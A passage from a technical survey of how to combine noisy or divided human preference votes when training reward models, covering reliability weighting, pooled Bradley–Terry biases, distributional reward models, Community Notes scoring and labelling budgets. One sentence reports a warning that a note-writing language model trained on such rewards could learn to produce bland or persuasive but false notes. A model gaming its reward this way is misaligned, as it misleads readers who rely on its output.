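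The experiments used three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and two datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, in which people had compared responses on a seven-point scale. The main alternatives were losses with hand-picked settings. One requires a larger score gap for stronger preferences, another multiplies the loss by the strength of the preference, and a third uses soft labels such as 0.95 and 0.75. Each method was scored on two benchmarks, which gives twelve combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. Ordinal regression with mirrored thresholds had the best average score in seven of them, losses with hand-picked settings in four, and a related threshold-based loss in one. This advantage is useful but less consistent than the paper's summary suggests.

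The thresholds make the method tolerant of annotators who use the scale differently. Shifting every label by one level left the average RewardBench score between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. The method was less precise at predicting the strength of preferences. On 448 test pairs, it predicted the exact level 30% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time, below the 85% stated in the paper's introduction.

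The paper also reports that the average score gap on wrongly ranked pairs fell from 3.8 with ordinary Bradley–Terry training to 0.5. Part of that drop may come from the penalty on the thresholds, which holds down the scale of the scores on all pairs, including correctly ranked ones.

### Agreement as a measure of strength

MultiPref, a public dataset of comparisons between chatbot responses, lets researchers test several measures of preference strength against each other. It has four annotations for each pair, from a pool of 227 crowd workers with different levels of expertise. Each annotation records whether the preference was slight or clear and how long the annotator took.

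Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, use such signals only to put comparisons in order. Their method collects a few comparisons whose strength signals are comparable, such as answers from the same annotator, and sorts them from the strongest preference to the weakest. It then trains the reward model so that the score gaps follow the same order and all exceed zero. For two comparisons with gaps g₁ and g₂, where the first preference is the stronger, the probability of the desired order is

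[exp(g₁) / (exp(g₁) + exp(g₂) + 1)] × [exp(g₂) / (exp(g₂) + 1)]

The 1 in each denominator represents a gap of zero, which must come last in the order. With only one comparison, the expression reduces to the Bradley–Terry probability. Only the order of the gaps matters, so the developer doesn't have to decide how large a score gap "clear" represents.

Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref with each signal and repeated the training 30 times. Ranking pairs by how much the four annotators agreed raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary Bradley–Terry training. It also matched the ordinary model's final result with about 30% fewer pairs. The annotators' own statements of how strong their preferences were added 0.6 points, which could be due to chance. Response times did not help, possibly because the annotators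 were also answering other questions about each pair.

In this experiment, agreement among four people was a better signal than one person's statement, but it also contains more judgements. The main comparison doesn't include a Bradley–Terry model trained on the vote shares, so it doesn't show whether the gain came from the ranking method or from using all four votes.

### Weighting annotators by reliability

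So far every vote has counted equally. If annotators differ in skill, a developer can do better by giving more weight to the reliable ones, but without known answers, their reliability has to be estimated from the votes. Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979. The developer starts with a guess at the answers, uses it to estimate each annotator's reliability, uses those estimates to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates stop changing.

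In the example below, five annotators have judged eight pairs. To keep the table readable, A is whichever response Ana chose.

| Pair | Ana | Ben | Cho | Dev | Eli | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | B | A | A | A |
| 2 | A | A | A | B | A | A |
| 3 | A | A | A | A | B | A |
| 4 | A | A | B | B | A | A |
| 5 | A | A | A | B | B | A |
| 6 | A | A | B | A | B | A |
| 7 | A | A | A | A | A | A |
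| 8 | A | A | B | B | B | B |

1. **Guess the answers.** The majority picks A on the first seven pairs and B on the eighth.
2. **Estimate each annotator's error rate.** Ana and Ben each disagree with the majority once, and the other three disagree three times each. To avoid error rates of exactly zero in so small a sample, we add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each record. Ana and Ben then have an error rate of 2/10, and the others 4/10.
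3. **Reweight the votes.** Each vote gets the weight log((1 − e)/e), which is 1.39 for Ana and Ben and 0.41 for the rest. On the eighth pair A now has a total of 2.77 and B has 1.22, so the answer changes to A, with a probability of 83%. The other seven answers stay the same.
4. **Repeat.** Measured against the new answers, Ana and Ben have made no mistakes and the others have each made four. Their error rates become 10% and 50%. No answer changes, so the procedure stops.

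The full method keeps the probabilities instead of choosing one answer for each pair in every round. When updating the error rates, it would count the eighth pair as 83% A and 17% B, so the estimates change more gradually. The final probabilities can then be used as soft labels.

The weight follows from Bayes' rule. If A and B are equally likely to be better before any votes, a vote for A from someone with error rate *e* multiplies the odds in A's favour by (1 − e)/e. The factors from independent votes multiply together, and taking logarithms turns their product into a sum of weights.

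| Error rate | Weight |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.20 |
| 20% | 1.39 |
| 30% | 0.85 |
| 40% | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 90% | −2.20 |

One annotator who is right 90% of the time therefore outweighs five who are right 60% of the time, since the one has a weight of 2.20 and the five have a combined weight of 5 × 0.405 = 2.03. If all five disagree with the one, the chance that the one is right is only 54%. Over many pairs, following the weights would still give an error rate of 10%, while a simple majority of the six, with ties broken by coin toss, would be wrong 23% of the time.

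Smaller differences in skill may not matter. If three annotators have error rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, the two weaker ones together slightly outweigh the best one, so the weighted vote always gives the same answer as the majority. Both are wrong 9.8% of the time.

An annotator who is reliably wrong, perhaps from misunderstanding which button means what, gets a negative weight, so each of their votes counts as evidence for the other response. Someone who errs 90% of the time is as informative as someone who errs 10% of the time, provided the two can be distinguished. The votes alone can't distinguish them, because the same votes would be equally probable if every true answer were reversed and every error rate *e* became 1 − *e*. The method therefore has to assume that most annotators are better than chance, which is why it usually starts from the majority vote.

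It also assumes that annotators err independently. Ana and Ben might have agreed all eight times because they are careful or because they both like long answers, and the table would look the same either way. Weighting can therefore strengthen a shared bias.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to votes that may also be ties. Instead of a single error rate, each annotator has a table with the probability of each answer given each possible correct answer. The table can describe an annotator who often votes for a tie but is otherwise accurate. Huang and colleagues discard pairs whose most probable answer is a tie, which loses the information that Liu and colleagues found in ties.

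The claim that the method treats annotators fairly when some have judged harder pairs than others is doubtful, because the tables contain nothing about how hard a pair is. When the method scores a pair as a toss-up between A and B, it counts a vote for either as half wrong, so an annotator who receives many such pairs will look less reliable than an equally careful one who receives easy pairs.

### What reliability weights have gained

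Most of the evidence comes from simulated annotators, whose true error rates the experimenters know. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 people comparing the movements of a walking robot, with individual error rates mostly between 15% and 40%. It estimated the weights in a single calculation from how each pair of annotators' votes varied together. If votes for A and B count as +1 and −1 and errors are independent, the average product of two people's votes is (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂), where e₁ and e₂ are their error rates, so people who agree with many others get larger weights.

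The weighted labels had a lower error rate than majority labels in about 90% of the crowds. The improvement was usually between zero and four percentage points, and it was larger when the annotators' error rates differed more. Chhan and colleagues then trained robots on labels from a crowd of 15 for which weighting lowered the error rate by about four points. The robots trained on weighted labels earned higher rewards on all three tasks than those trained on majority labels. The advantage mostly disappeared with a crowd for which the two kinds of label were about equally accurate. The method requires every annotator to label every pair, which is rare in large preference datasets.

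Zhang and Kashima (2021), in *Batch Reinforcement Learning from Crowds*, studied a crowd closer to what a labelling website supplies. It had 2,500 simulated annotators who gave at most 20 labels each and were right 70% of the time on average. They built on an earlier model called Crowd-BT, which combines each annotator's error rate with the Bradley–Terry model:

P(label favours A) = (1 − e) × σ(z) + e × σ(−z)

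The first term covers the case where the annotator answers correctly, and the second covers a mistake. Deep Crowd-BT, a variant of this model, replaces the annotator's fixed error rate with a small network that estimates the reliability of each label. The network takes into account who gave the label, how others voted on the same pair and the size of the score gap, so it can allow for pairs that are hard to judge.

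Zhang and Kashima used the resulting reward models to train players of four Atari games. Deep Crowd-BT gave the best final scores on Seaquest and Enduro. On the other two games, majority voting ended up close behind but took longer to reach those scores. The simpler Crowd-BT model did slightly better than Deep Crowd-BT on Breakout and clearly worse on Seaquest. With three repetitions per game, these results give modest support for weighting and weaker support for the more complicated Deep Crowd-BT.

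Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, use the same formula as Crowd-BT to train language models directly. Their method works even when each pair has only one label, because the model under training acts as a second voter. In the Bradley–Terry case, the log-odds that a label is right are

log((1 − e)/e) + the score gap in the label's favour

If an annotator with a 20% error rate prefers a response that the model scores 2.2 points below the other, the log-odds that the label is right are 1.39 − 2.20 = −0.81, which is a probability of 31%. Training then gives 31% of the pair's weight to the label and 69% to its opposite. The annotator's new reliability estimate is the average of these probabilities over all their labels.

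Cao and colleagues applied this to four training methods and two language models. It generally raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which an AI judge compares chatbot responses, by up to 7.0 percentage points. They also report clear gains on MultiPref, which used human annotators. They prove that the method recovers each annotator's true reliability if the model's predicted preferences are already correct. In practice, though, the model learns from the same labels it is used to assess. If most annotators favored flattery and the model has learned to predict that preference, the method will rate the careful annotators who resisted flattery as less reliable.

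Huang and colleagues also use the reliabilities to give a pair more weight in training when reliable annotators agree on it. The formula has a milder effect than its description suggests, because the weight always lies between 0.5 and 1, so an evenly split pair keeps at least half the weight of a unanimous one. Reliability scores run from 0 to 1, so a reliably wrong annotator has almost no influence on this weight, although the earlier step can still reverse that person's votes. They report better results than standard training methods, but their comparison doesn't separate the effect of the weights from that of the inferred answers.

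Across these experiments, weighting helps most when some annotators are much worse than others. A developer who has already used test questions to remove careless annotators has less to gain from weighting.

### When there are too few votes per annotator

Estimating an annotator's reliability takes many labels, and in large crowds each annotator often provides only a few. Suppose an annotator's true error rate is 30%. An estimate based on 20 labels has a standard error of 10 percentage points, even when the right answers are known. An estimate of 20% would give a weight of 1.39 and an estimate of 40% a weight of 0.41, so two equally skilled people could easily get weights that differ by more than a factor of three.

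Whether such estimates are still useful depends on how much annotators really differ. The random variance in a measured error rate is about e(1 − e)/n, where *n* here is the number of labels from that annotator. If the true error rates have a standard deviation of *d*, the real differences are as large as the random ones when

n ≈ e(1 − e) / d²

In Zhang and Kashima's crowd, the average *e* was 30% and *d* was 14 percentage points, so 11 labels per annotator were enough to reach that point. This helps explain why weighting could work with only 20. In a more uniform crowd, with an average *e* of 20% and a *d* of 5 points, it takes 64. Real projects need more labels than the formula gives, because they also have to estimate the right answers.

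MultiPref has 5,323 different prompts and four annotations per pair, so its 227 annotators gave an average of at least 90 labels each. That should be enough to identify the clearly careless ones. But the workload may be uneven, and annotators with the fewest labels tend to get the most extreme estimates. For example, someone who has judged five pairs without a mistake has a measured error rate of zero and therefore an infinite weight.

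The usual protection is to pull each annotator's estimated error rate towards the crowd's average, as the imaginary answers did in the worked example. In a crowd like Zhang and Kashima's, adding seven right and three wrong imaginary answers for an annotator who got all five labels right gives an error rate of 3/15, or 20%, and a weight of 1.39. The fewer labels an annotator has given, the closer their weight stays to the average annotator's 0.85. If everyone has given only one or two labels, the weights are nearly equal, and the developer might as well use the plain vote share.

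## When the voters want different things

In Gooding and Mansoor's road-trip example, 22 annotators split 11–11 over two summaries. One summary may be better and half the annotators may have missed that, in which case more careful annotators would settle the matter. But if some readers want detail and others want brevity, nobody made a mistake, and a thousand more votes would still split about evenly. When people want different things, majority votes and reliability weights treat the smaller group's preferences as errors, and reliability weights also discount its members' votes on other pairs.

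### Telling error from difference of opinion

A vote count can't show whether voters disagree because some made mistakes or because they want different things, but other evidence can help. Repeating a question exposes slips, because people with a settled preference will give the same answer. People also tend to apply the same preference across pairs, so someone who picks the shorter response on one prompt will tend to do so on the next. A bias such as falling for flattery is consistent across pairs too, so someone still has to read the pairs to tell it from a preference.

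In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the individual votes behind each label in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They called a pair divided if annotators preferred different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. By that definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divided. They sorted the causes into ten categories, and a pair could belong to several.

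| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
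| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Factual errors or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Only the last row clearly describes pairs with a right answer, where one annotator may have noticed a false statement that another missed. Zhang and colleagues concluded that most disagreements come from personal preferences, and Yeh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the HH data. The exact percentages are less certain, because the researchers judged the causes themselves and agreed with one another only moderately. A misclick on a pair whose responses differ in length could also be mistaken for a disagreement about length.

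Vague instructions can also divide annotators. Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that InstructGPT's instructions asked for "helpful, truthful, and harmless" outputs without making clear whose standard to apply. One annotator might follow company policy while another follows personal judgement. Clearer instructions would reduce this kind of disagreement without collecting more votes.

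### How reward models score divided pairs

A reward model should ideally show a weaker preference where people disagree. Zhang and colleagues tested this with models built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. On MultiPref pairs where no annotator opposed the majority, a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels gave its preferred response an average win probability of 79%. On divided pairs, its preferences were about as strong. Training on every individual vote, which is equivalent to training on vote shares, lowered that average to 67% for agreed pairs, but the model still didn't distinguish them from divided ones.

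Even if a reward model could recognise from the text of a new pair which responses will divide people, it couldn't express this with a single score. A score gap of zero can mean that everyone finds two responses equally good, or that half the population strongly prefers each. Replacing the annotators with an AI judge doesn't solve the problem. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested declared a winner on 74% of the MultiPref pairs that annotators disagreed on and 73% of those they agreed on.

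### What pooled votes produce

Suppose that 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Everyone answers without error, and the developer compares all three pairs equally often. Fitting one Bradley–Terry model to the pooled votes gives these predictions:

| Comparison | People who prefer the first | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
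| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The fitted model scores B about 0.3 points higher than A, although 60% of people prefer A to B, because training makes each response's total predicted wins match its actual wins. A response with a higher score is predicted to win more often overall, so the scores must rank the responses by their average win rates, which are 70% for B, 60% for A and 20% for C.

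Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this holds in general when developers sample pairs uniformly and have unlimited data. Pooled training then ranks responses by the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a response one point each time a voter ranks a rival below it. Here B earns an average of 1.4 points per voter, A 1.2 and C 0.4. The researchers call the voter's identity "hidden context", meaning information that affects the labels but never reaches the reward model.

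B is a defensible winner, since nobody ranks it last and 40% of people rank A last. But the result depends on how often the developer samples each pair. If the developer compares A with B more than twice as often as each of them with C, A comes first. If C never appears in the data, A leads by about 0.4 points. The developer can therefore reverse the order of A and B by adding comparisons with C, even though nobody ranks C first.

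*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives the general reason. Apart from a constant, the Bradley–Terry loss is the average mismatch between the true vote shares and the predicted ones, weighted by how often each pair occurs. If some set of scores matches all the shares exactly, the weights don't affect the best fit. In the example, no set of scores can match them all, so the fit gives more weight to accuracy on the most frequent pairs.

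Majority voting can also change the winner. If three random people vote on each pair and the developer keeps only the majority label, A wins 65% of its comparisons with B and 65% with C, but B still comes first. With five votes per pair, A's share rises to 68% and A moves ahead. More votes make each label more likely to match the majority's preference, so buying more votes to reduce noise can also reduce the influence of the 40%.

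Comparisons also don't record how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to the 20% who need it and inconveniences everyone else by 1 point. Including it would bring an average benefit of 1.2 points, yet 80% of the labels would favour answers without it. The researchers prove that no method can always rank answers by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are.

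Numerical ratings can recover the average benefit if people's scales are comparable, but they give more influence to people with extreme views. Pooled comparisons rank responses in the same order as average benefit when people's judgements vary independently and in the same way for every response, as random errors might. The two orders can differ when the variation depends on the response, as it does when only some users need the grant.

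The Borda count also rewards insincere votes. If the 60% pretended to prefer C to B, A would win with 1.2 points, against 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B. Paid annotators may not care which response wins, but users who vote on political content often will.

### Predicting a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response. One version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation *s*, which represents how much people differ about the response. The probability that someone prefers A to B is

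P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a curve shaped much like the logistic function. If the means differ by 1, the model predicts 92% agreement when both standard deviations are 0.5, and 64% when both are 2. A second version divides the range of scores into fixed steps and predicts a probability for each step.

The researchers tested this on the HH data, without indicating to the reward model which pairs were labeled for helpfulness and which for harmlessness. In the mean-and-deviation version, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained only on helpfulness labels and 77% when it was trained only on harmlessness labels. The figure fell to 53% when it was trained on both, so the conflict was detectable in the model's scores.

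They then used the predictions against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful response from a chatbot. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of label scored the harmful response above a safe one on 25% of jailbreak prompts. The version with fixed steps did worse, at 32%, when they judged responses by their average predicted scores. When they used the bottom 1% of each response's predicted scores instead, the rate fell to 13%, with helpfulness accuracy two points below the ordinary model's. This method works as a veto for anyone who strongly dislikes a response, which suits harmful content but might also penalise a joke or a blunt opinion that most people would enjoy.

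The method needs no extra labels, but it is worse at detecting disagreement between people than between two labelling tasks. Zhang and colleagues compared it with their own versions, which learn from several votes on each pair. In the table below, detection is the chance that a model rates a random divided pair as more divisive than a random agreed pair, so guessing gives 0.50. The accuracies are low partly because the test counts every annotator's vote.

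| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66% | 0.46 | 68% | 0.48 |
| Bradley–Terry, all votes | 65% | 0.44 | 68% | 0.49 |
| Mean and deviation, Siththaranjan and colleagues | 53% | 0.55 | 57% | 0.57 |
| Mean and deviation, Zhang and colleagues | 66% | 0.62 | 68% | 0.58 |
| Distribution over ratings from 1 to 5 | – | – | 66% | 0.65 |

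Zhang and colleagues' mean-and-deviation model also learns from ties and from the difference between slight and clear preferences. It fits the full distribution of answers to each pair and is as accurate as an ordinary reward model. The training data is expensive because each pair needs several votes (three to five in HelpSteer2), but the trained model needs no votes on new pairs. The best score for detecting pairs that divide voters is 0.65, which is too low for reliable detection.

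### A reward model for each group

A developer who knows who gave each label can train several reward models and match each person to one of them. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* does this with a procedure that resembles Dawid and Skene's:

1. **Assign each user to a group.** The method checks which group's reward model best predicts the user's labels.
2. **Retrain each group's model.** The group's own labels count fully and everyone else's count a little, which stops a small group's model from overfitting.
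3. **Repeat** until training reaches its stopping point.

All the reward models share one network for interpreting the robot's movements, and this network is trained without preference labels. Only the final scoring component has to learn from the smaller pool of labels in each group.

The experiments used 30 simulated users, each of whom rated 50 or 100 short clips of a walking robot as good or bad. Robots trained with three or five groups of users ranked first or close to first on average satisfaction and on satisfaction among the worst-off 30% of users. They generally did better than robots trained on pooled labels or for each user separately. The pattern largely held when the experimenters corrupted 16% or 28% of the labels. The simulated users all judged the same three qualities with different weights, so their preferences were simpler than those of real people.

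Grouping labelers increases the amount of data needed in two ways. It divides the labels, so 1,500 labels split evenly among five groups leave 300 for each. It also requires enough labels from each person to tell which group they belong to. Suppose two groups disagree on a fifth of all pairs and label errors occur 20% of the time. If someone labels 20 pairs, only about four help identify that person's group, and the method will choose the right group about 90% of the time even if both groups' reward models are accurate. With 50 pairs, this rises to 98%. If everyone has to use the same chatbot, the developer must still compromise by deciding how much weight each group gets.

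### Crediting support across a divide

X, formerly Twitter, has a system for finding compromises between groups. In its Community Notes programme, volunteers add context to potentially misleading posts, and X shows a note if enough contributors from different points of view rate it as helpful. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, describe the core formula, which replaced a majority rule in early 2022. It predicts the rating that rater *u* gives to note *n* as

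predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here μ is the average tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is the rater's leniency. The numbers f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, so their product is large when the two are aligned. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness score. A note counts as Helpful if i_n is at least 0.40 and Not Helpful if it is −0.08 or lower. Any note in between needs more ratings.

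The formula estimates viewpoints from past ratings, not from raters' stated politics. Training penalises large values of i_u and i_n five times as heavily as large values of f_u and f_n, so the model tends to explain ratings by viewpoint first. A note gets a high i_n only for support that viewpoint can't explain.

For example, suppose that μ is 0.3, every rater is equally lenient, and earlier ratings have placed the raters at +1 or −1. Helpful counts as 1 and Not Helpful as 0. The old rule needed 84% of ratings to be positive. If we ignore the small effect of the penalties, two notes with ten ratings each would score as follows.

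| Note | Helpful ratings from the +1 side | Helpful ratings from the −1 side | Total | Old rule | i_n | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 9 of 9 | 0 of 1 | 90% | Helpful | 0.2 | Needs more ratings |
| Broadly liked note | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 80% | No label | 0.5 | Helpful |

Scoring notes this way requires many ratings. Each note needs at least five, and each rater must have given at least ten. The system also drops raters whose ratings systematically diverge from the consensus. In the seven months after the change, these filters kept 59% of notes and 17% of raters, and many of the notes they kept still got no label. The current rules may differ, because X announced a pilot of a new scoring method in November 2025, according to a public comment published by the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions.

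The evidence that the formula selects better notes is weak. Bertani and colleagues asked outside evaluators to judge 80 notes from before the change and 80 from after it. The later notes scored higher on average, but the difference could be due to chance. The researchers also sampled notes without regard to whether the system had labelled them helpful, so the comparison tested what people wrote more than what the formula chose. Raters' estimated viewpoints became less sharply divided after the change, but the number of raters doubled in the same period, and the study can't rule out other causes.

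In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), Li, De and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes at X, propose using the formula to train language models that write notes. A reward model would predict how different types of users would rate a draft, and the i_n calculated from those ratings would be the reward. People would still decide which notes to publish. Li and colleagues warn that the language model might learn to write bland notes that offend nobody, or persuasive notes that are false. They suggest also rewarding novelty to discourage bland notes, but report no experiments.

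The same approach could in principle score chatbot responses, although MultiPref has only four votes per pair and a note needs five ratings. The approach would limit what a majority can impose, but it would give a minority little power to get what it wants. The Pell Grant answer would score badly under this formula too, because most high-income users would rate it unhelpful.

### What the annotators stand for

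How much a developer should do to preserve disagreement depends on why they consulted annotators. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' judgement to more cases than the designers have time for, provide evidence about something the designers want to know, or have some authority to decide how the system should behave.

Coyne counts InstructGPT as an example of extending the designers' judgement. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, and they favoured annotators who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. On this view, disagreements between annotators are noise around one standard. A majority label is usually enough, and a vote share can preserve mistakes. If a quarter of annotators overlook a false claim, a soft label of 0.75 lowers the reward model's confidence in a correct judgement.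 Denoising is not unfair to minority views here, because the annotators' job was never to represent anyone, and a developer who wants a different standard can change the instructions.

Those who think annotators should have a say object that majority labels turn one group's preferences into the standard. Zhang and colleagues argue that the resulting language models learn to serve a single perspective even where people disagree, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that the harm can fall on those with the most at stake. Coyne writes that if the labels are meant to measure what a community thinks, they should record the vote share, and agreement between annotators is the wrong test of quality. Selecting annotators because they agree with the designers would also undermine any claim that those annotators represent the public.

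This doesn't rule out majority voting. Coyne notes that people often accept majority rule as fair, particularly when those who lose one vote can expect to win others. That defence is weaker for a group that loses on every pair of a certain type, as the low-income students do. A diverse group of voters may also help when the question is factual, because people outside a group may not foresee how a response would harm its members.

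Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions and choosing the annotators' role for each. Developers who applied this to the causes of disagreement that Zhang and colleagues found would combine votes on factual errors, where extra votes and reliability weights can help. For refusals, they could set an explicit policy or consult a representative panel. For length and format, they could keep the vote shares or let users choose.

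All of these options require the individual votes, which many datasets discard. HelpSteer2 originally included only combined labels and left out the examples with the most disagreement, so Zhang and colleagues needed help from its creators to study that disagreement. Nobody can recover individual votes from a majority label, but a developer who stores each vote with an anonymous identifier for the voter can still calculate the majority label later.

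## Spending a budget on more votes or more pairs

Storing every vote is cheap, but collecting several votes on one pair uses money that could pay for labels on new pairs. A developer who can afford 12,000 votes could label 12,000 pairs once each or 4,000 pairs three times each. The second dataset has more accurate labels but only a third as many pairs. If errors are random and new pairs cost little, it is usually better to label more pairs once each.

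### What a noisy label is worth

Random errors leave right labels ahead of wrong ones by only 1 − 2e of the total, so the signal from *n* labels adds up to n(1 − 2e). Random variation also builds up, partly from the errors and partly from which pairs happen to be in the dataset, but it grows only with √n. The ratio of signal to random variation is therefore √n × (1 − 2e). For *N* error-free labels the ratio would be √N, so the two datasets are about equally informative when

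N = n(1 − 2e)²

This *N* is the effective number of labels. At an error rate *e* of 20%, each label is worth 0.36 of an error-free one. A majority vote of three has an error rate of 10.4%, which raises the worth of a pair to 0.63. Each pair is then worth 1.7 times as much but takes three times the votes, so it is better to label more pairs once each.

| Error rate of one vote | 12,000 pairs, one vote each | 4,000 pairs, majority of three | 2,400 pairs, majority of five |
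|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7,680 | 3,560 | 2,320 |
| 20% | 4,320 | 2,510 | 1,880 |
| 30% | 1,920 | 1,290 | 1,090 |
| 40% | 480 | 350 | 320 |

Single labels beat majority votes by less as the voters get noisier, but they always stay ahead, because a majority of three uses three votes and is worth at most 2.25 single labels.

Learning theory gives the same dependence on *e*. According to *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019), a standard bound on the number of labels needed to reach a given accuracy grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e)². A developer could instead buy enough votes on each example to make nearly every majority label correct, but the bound for that approach is of the same order and slightly worse.

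The effective number is a rule of thumb. It assumes that errors are random and equally likely on every pair, so it doesn't account for a shared bias. If 60% of voters choose the worse response because it flatters them, 1 − 2e is −0.2. Squaring that gives each label a small positive value, even though the labels teach the reward model the wrong preference. The rule also assumes that new pairs are as useful as the old ones, but a large *n* doesn't guarantee a better reward model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs to its starting dataset brought almost no improvement.

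Practical advice often favours repeated votes anyway. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends using three human annotators per pair and discarding pairs with less than 70% agreement. With three voters, that leaves only unanimous pairs, because a 2–1 vote is 67% agreement. If *e* is 20%, about 2,080 of the 4,000 pairs would survive. Only 1.5% of their labels would be wrong, but the effective number of labels would be about 1,950, less than half that of 12,000 single labels.

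### Charging for each new pair

So far only the votes have cost anything. Suppose that making a pair costs as much as *c* votes. A pair with one vote then costs 1 + c, and a pair with three votes costs 3 + c. At an *e* of 20%, the majority of three is the better purchase when

(3 + c) / (1 + c) < 1.74

which means that *c* must exceed about 1.7. The threshold is 4.1 votes when *e* is 10% and 1.0 when *e* is 30%, so noisier voters make repetition worthwhile sooner.

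For chatbot replies, producing a pair rarely costs that much. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that human annotation cost $0.10 to $0.70 per pair and took between ten seconds and five minutes. At those prices, 1.7 votes cost $0.17 to $1.19, and a language model can usually write two replies for far less. A second vote on the same pair doesn't save reading time either, because the new annotator has to read it from the beginning.

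Buying several votes per pair can be worthwhile when examples are expensive to produce, such as when someone has to run a robot or pay an expert to write each one. If a pair costs as much as ten votes and *e* is 20%, a budget equal to 12,000 votes buys 1,091 pairs with one vote each, 923 with three or 800 with five. The effective numbers of pairs are about 390, 580 and 630. With seven votes each, the effective number falls slightly, to about 620.

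A developer whose examples are expensive to produce can compare existing ones in new pairs before paying for repeated votes. Ten recorded robot runs on the same task make 45 possible pairs, and each new comparison adds information about two runs. The developer doesn't need to compare every pair. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues, 2023) scored items with Elo ratings from randomly chosen comparisons. In simulated and real data, the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grew as N log N, where *N* is the number of items, while the number of possible pairs grows as N². Pairs that share a run are less independent than the rule of thumb assumes, so 45 of them provide less information than 45 pairs of separate runs.

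Extra effort can also go into finding a better example to compare. *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) studies comparisons that include the best of *N* responses to a prompt. It recommends a larger *N* when human labels are scarce, and a smaller *N* with more comparisons when an AI judge makes labels cheap. According to the paper, finding the best response takes log₂N pairwise comparisons, but log₂N is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. With eight responses, a tournament has three rounds and seven comparisons, so the extra human effort is larger than the paper's figure implies.

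### Keeping every vote or only the majority

The rule of thumb doesn't account for the information lost when three votes are reduced to their majority. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2026) compares training on majority labels with training on every vote (or, equivalently, on vote shares).

Their mathematical model is linear. It describes an example by a list of numbers called features, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The higher the total, the more likely a voter is to give one answer rather than the other, and all voters share the same weights. The last layer of a reward model works in the same way, using features that the rest of the network has extracted from the response. For a pair of responses,

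score gap = sum of weight × (feature of A − feature of B)

The differences between the two responses' features therefore replace the example, and the score gap replaces the total. If the logistic function links the gap to the votes, this is the Bradley–Terry model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. The match is exact only while the features stay fixed, but training usually changes the whole network.

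The theorem covers two properties of the fitted weights. Their direction, meaning their sizes relative to one another, determines which response scores higher. Their overall size determines how wide the score gaps are and how confident the predictions are. Suppose that there are many pairs, *m* independent votes on each, and normally distributed features. Then:

- If the developer trains on every vote, the variance of the direction is proportional to 1/(n × m), and the overall size is correct on average.
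- If the developer keeps only the majority, the variance is proportional to roughly 1/(n × √m), and the scores are too large by a factor of about √m.

With nine votes per pair, the first method cuts the variance to about a ninth and the second only to about a third.

Majority voting loses this information because only close pairs reveal much about the weights. When the gap is wide, nearly everyone agrees, so another vote adds little. With *m* votes, the majority is uncertain only if the gap is smaller than about 1/√m. Roughly one pair in √m is that close, and the majority labels on the others mostly confirm which response people prefer.

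The scores grow because the reward model learns to predict the majority vote instead of an individual vote. At a true gap of 1, an individual voter prefers A 73% of the time, but a majority of nine voters prefers A 93% of the time. An individual voter would prefer A that often only at a gap of 2.7.

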